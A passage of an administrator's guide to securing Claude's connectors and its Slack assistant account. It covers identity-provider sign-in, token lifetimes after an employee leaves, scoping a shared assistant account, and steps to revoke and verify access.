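The administrator also has to decide whether to leave individual sign-in on. If both methods are on, Claude tries managed authorization first and, if that fails, asks the employee to sign in individually. This lets people keep working when the identity provider has a problem. But if Okta denies an employee access, that employee might still be able to connect, perhaps with a personal account or broader scopes. A company that relies on centrally set scopes should require the connector to use the company login.

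### How long old tokens last

When an employee leaves, the administrator removes them from the identity provider, which then stops issuing assertions for them. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes this as taking effect "immediately across all MCP clients", but Anthropic says existing sessions last until the connector's access token expires or someone revokes it. Anthropic's account is the safer assumption, because the connector's server can accept a valid token without contacting the identity provider.

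If nobody revokes the token, the longest that access can continue is:

assertion lifetime + access token lifetime

The assertion's lifetime counts because, under the draft, Claude can exchange an assertion for a new access token until the assertion expires. With a five-minute assertion, the limits are:

| Access token lifetime | Longest access after removal |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes |
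| 24 hours, as in the draft's example | 24 hours 5 minutes |

Le Fil IA's *Contrôler l'accès des agents IA avec Okta Cross App Access* (2026), an AI-written news summary, describes a test with Okta and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore. After an administrator removed a user's access to the agent, Okta refused new requests within about a second, and existing tokens expired within five minutes. The extra checks added about 0.6 seconds to a request that took about 30 seconds.

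Short-lived access tokens needn't interrupt employees, because Claude renews access in the background using a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider. An administrator should check that deactivating an employee also cancels the refresh token. Anthropic's launch post says administrators can shorten the lifetime of access tokens, but its developer guide says the connector's authorization server sets it. A company can therefore shorten it only if the connector offers that setting.

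Parecki and colleagues advise the connector's server not to issue its own refresh token. If it did, Claude might be able to renew access after the employee had left.

### Giving the assistant its own account

Claude Tag, which works in Slack, can use an account that belongs to the assistant and not to any employee. Anthropic's *Give Claude access to your tools* recommends a separate account for each service:

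| Service | Account to create | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace | A user such as `claude@` the company's domain | Share only the folders and calendars it needs |
| Datadog, Snowflake, Sentry | A service account | Choose a read-only role or one project |
| Linear, Asana | A separate user with its own access token | Add it only to the projects it needs |
| Amazon or Google cloud | A separate cloud identity | Write the narrowest policy that covers the work |

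Restricting what the account can open limits access to chosen items even where the provider's scopes can't. A scope for reading all of Drive reaches only two folders if the account can open only those two. Claude Tag has no setting of its own for folders or projects, so the limit has to be on the account. Administrators can restrict the type of web request (for example, allowing `GET` and blocking `DELETE`), but that doesn't control which records a request returns.

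Google's domain-wide delegation can undo this protection because it lets a service account act as other people in the organisation, potentially anyone. Anthropic advises restricting it to the assistant's own user and the fewest possible scopes. An administrator should check where that restriction is enforced, because a limit set only in Claude wouldn't stop someone who stole the key. Leaving the scope field blank requests `cloud-platform`, so that field also needs filling in.

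Signing in as the assistant's Google user avoids delegation but offers no choice of scopes. It suits an account that can open only a few shared folders, although the assistant may still be able to edit files in those folders unless they are shared as view-only.

When an administrator adds the first credential for a service from Claude Tag's "Connectors" tab, it works by default in every Slack channel as soon as they save it. To avoid this, the administrator can add the credential from a single channel's page or put it in a new "bundle", a set of access rights that applies nowhere until someone assigns it.

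### A finance chief in a group channel

Suppose a finance chief, two analysts and nine sales managers share a Slack channel. The chief and the analysts can open all 300 files in the finance folder, but the sales managers can open only 40. The chief wants Claude to answer budget questions in the channel.

If Claude's own account can open the whole folder, a sales manager can ask about any of the other 260 files. Anthropic confirms that Claude can read and summarise a document in a channel even if the person asking can't open it. The account should therefore reach only the files that every member may open:

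files the account can open ⊆ U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ U₁₂

Here each U is the set of files that one member of the channel may open, so the account should get the 40 files that every member may open. If a contractor who may open only ten of them joins the channel, the company has to limit the account to those ten or keep the contractor out.

Alternatively, Claude can use the finance chief's own connector when the chief asks a question. The table compares this option with an account limited to the 40 files.

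| | Claude's own account | The chief's connector |
|---|---|---|
| Finance files Claude can reach | 40 | 300 |
| Whose requests can use it | Everyone's | Only the chief's |
| Who can read an answer posted in the channel | Everyone | Everyone |
| Whose name the work appears under | Claude's | The chief's |
| Can it do scheduled work in the channel? | Yes | No |

Answers that draw on the chief's connector can leak information. If the chief chooses "Allow", Claude holds back results that look sensitive and posts the rest directly. Anthropic warns that this check doesn't consider whether other members have the same access, so a figure from a restricted file could reach the sales managers. "Allow with review" shows the chief every result before it is posted. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can require that review for everyone, but no setting turns off personal connectors in channels.

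For this team, the shared account is better for routine questions about the 40 files. The chief can ask about the other files in a direct message to Claude, where nobody else sees the reply.

A separate account also keeps the assistant's actions from looking like an employee's in the provider's log. But the log won't show which of the 12 people made the request. To find out, an investigator would have to match the log with the Slack conversation.

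### Revoking access and checking that it worked

Removing an employee from the identity provider ends only the access that depends on that provider. The employee may also have connected services individually, and a service account keeps working after the person who created it leaves.

| Access | What to withdraw | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Managed authorization | The employee's account and refresh tokens at the identity provider, and any live access token at the connector's authorization server | A new connection fails, and so does a call from an old session |
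| Individual sign-in | The grant at each provider | The connector no longer appears among the account's connected apps |
| The assistant's own account | Its key or sign-in at the provider, then the credential in Claude | The provider refuses a harmless request made with the old key |
| Domain-wide delegation | The service account's authorisation in Google's admin settings, and its key | An attempt to act as a test user fails |

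If a key for the assistant's own account may have been stolen, the administrator should cancel it at the provider before deleting the credential from Claude Tag. Claude Tag applies credential changes within about a minute, even in existing conversations, but deleting a credential there doesn't cancel the key at the provider, so anyone with a copy could still use it.

Anthropic lets an administrator send whoever handles the key a link for entering it directly into Claude, which avoids sharing it by email or chat. But that person may still have a copy, so if they leave, the company should also create a new key and delete the old one.

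A company can test managed authorization with a spare employee account before anyone leaves:

1. Connect the account, run a harmless search through Claude and leave the session open.
2. Remove the account's access in the identity provider and note the time.
3. Try to connect from a new session. Claude should fail to connect and should not offer individual sign-in.
4. Repeat the search in the old session until it fails, and compare the delay with the expected limit.
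5. Check the provider's log for later calls.

If the connector's tokens should last one hour but the old session still works after 24 hours, something else is renewing its access, probably a refresh token from the connector's server or an earlier individual sign-in.
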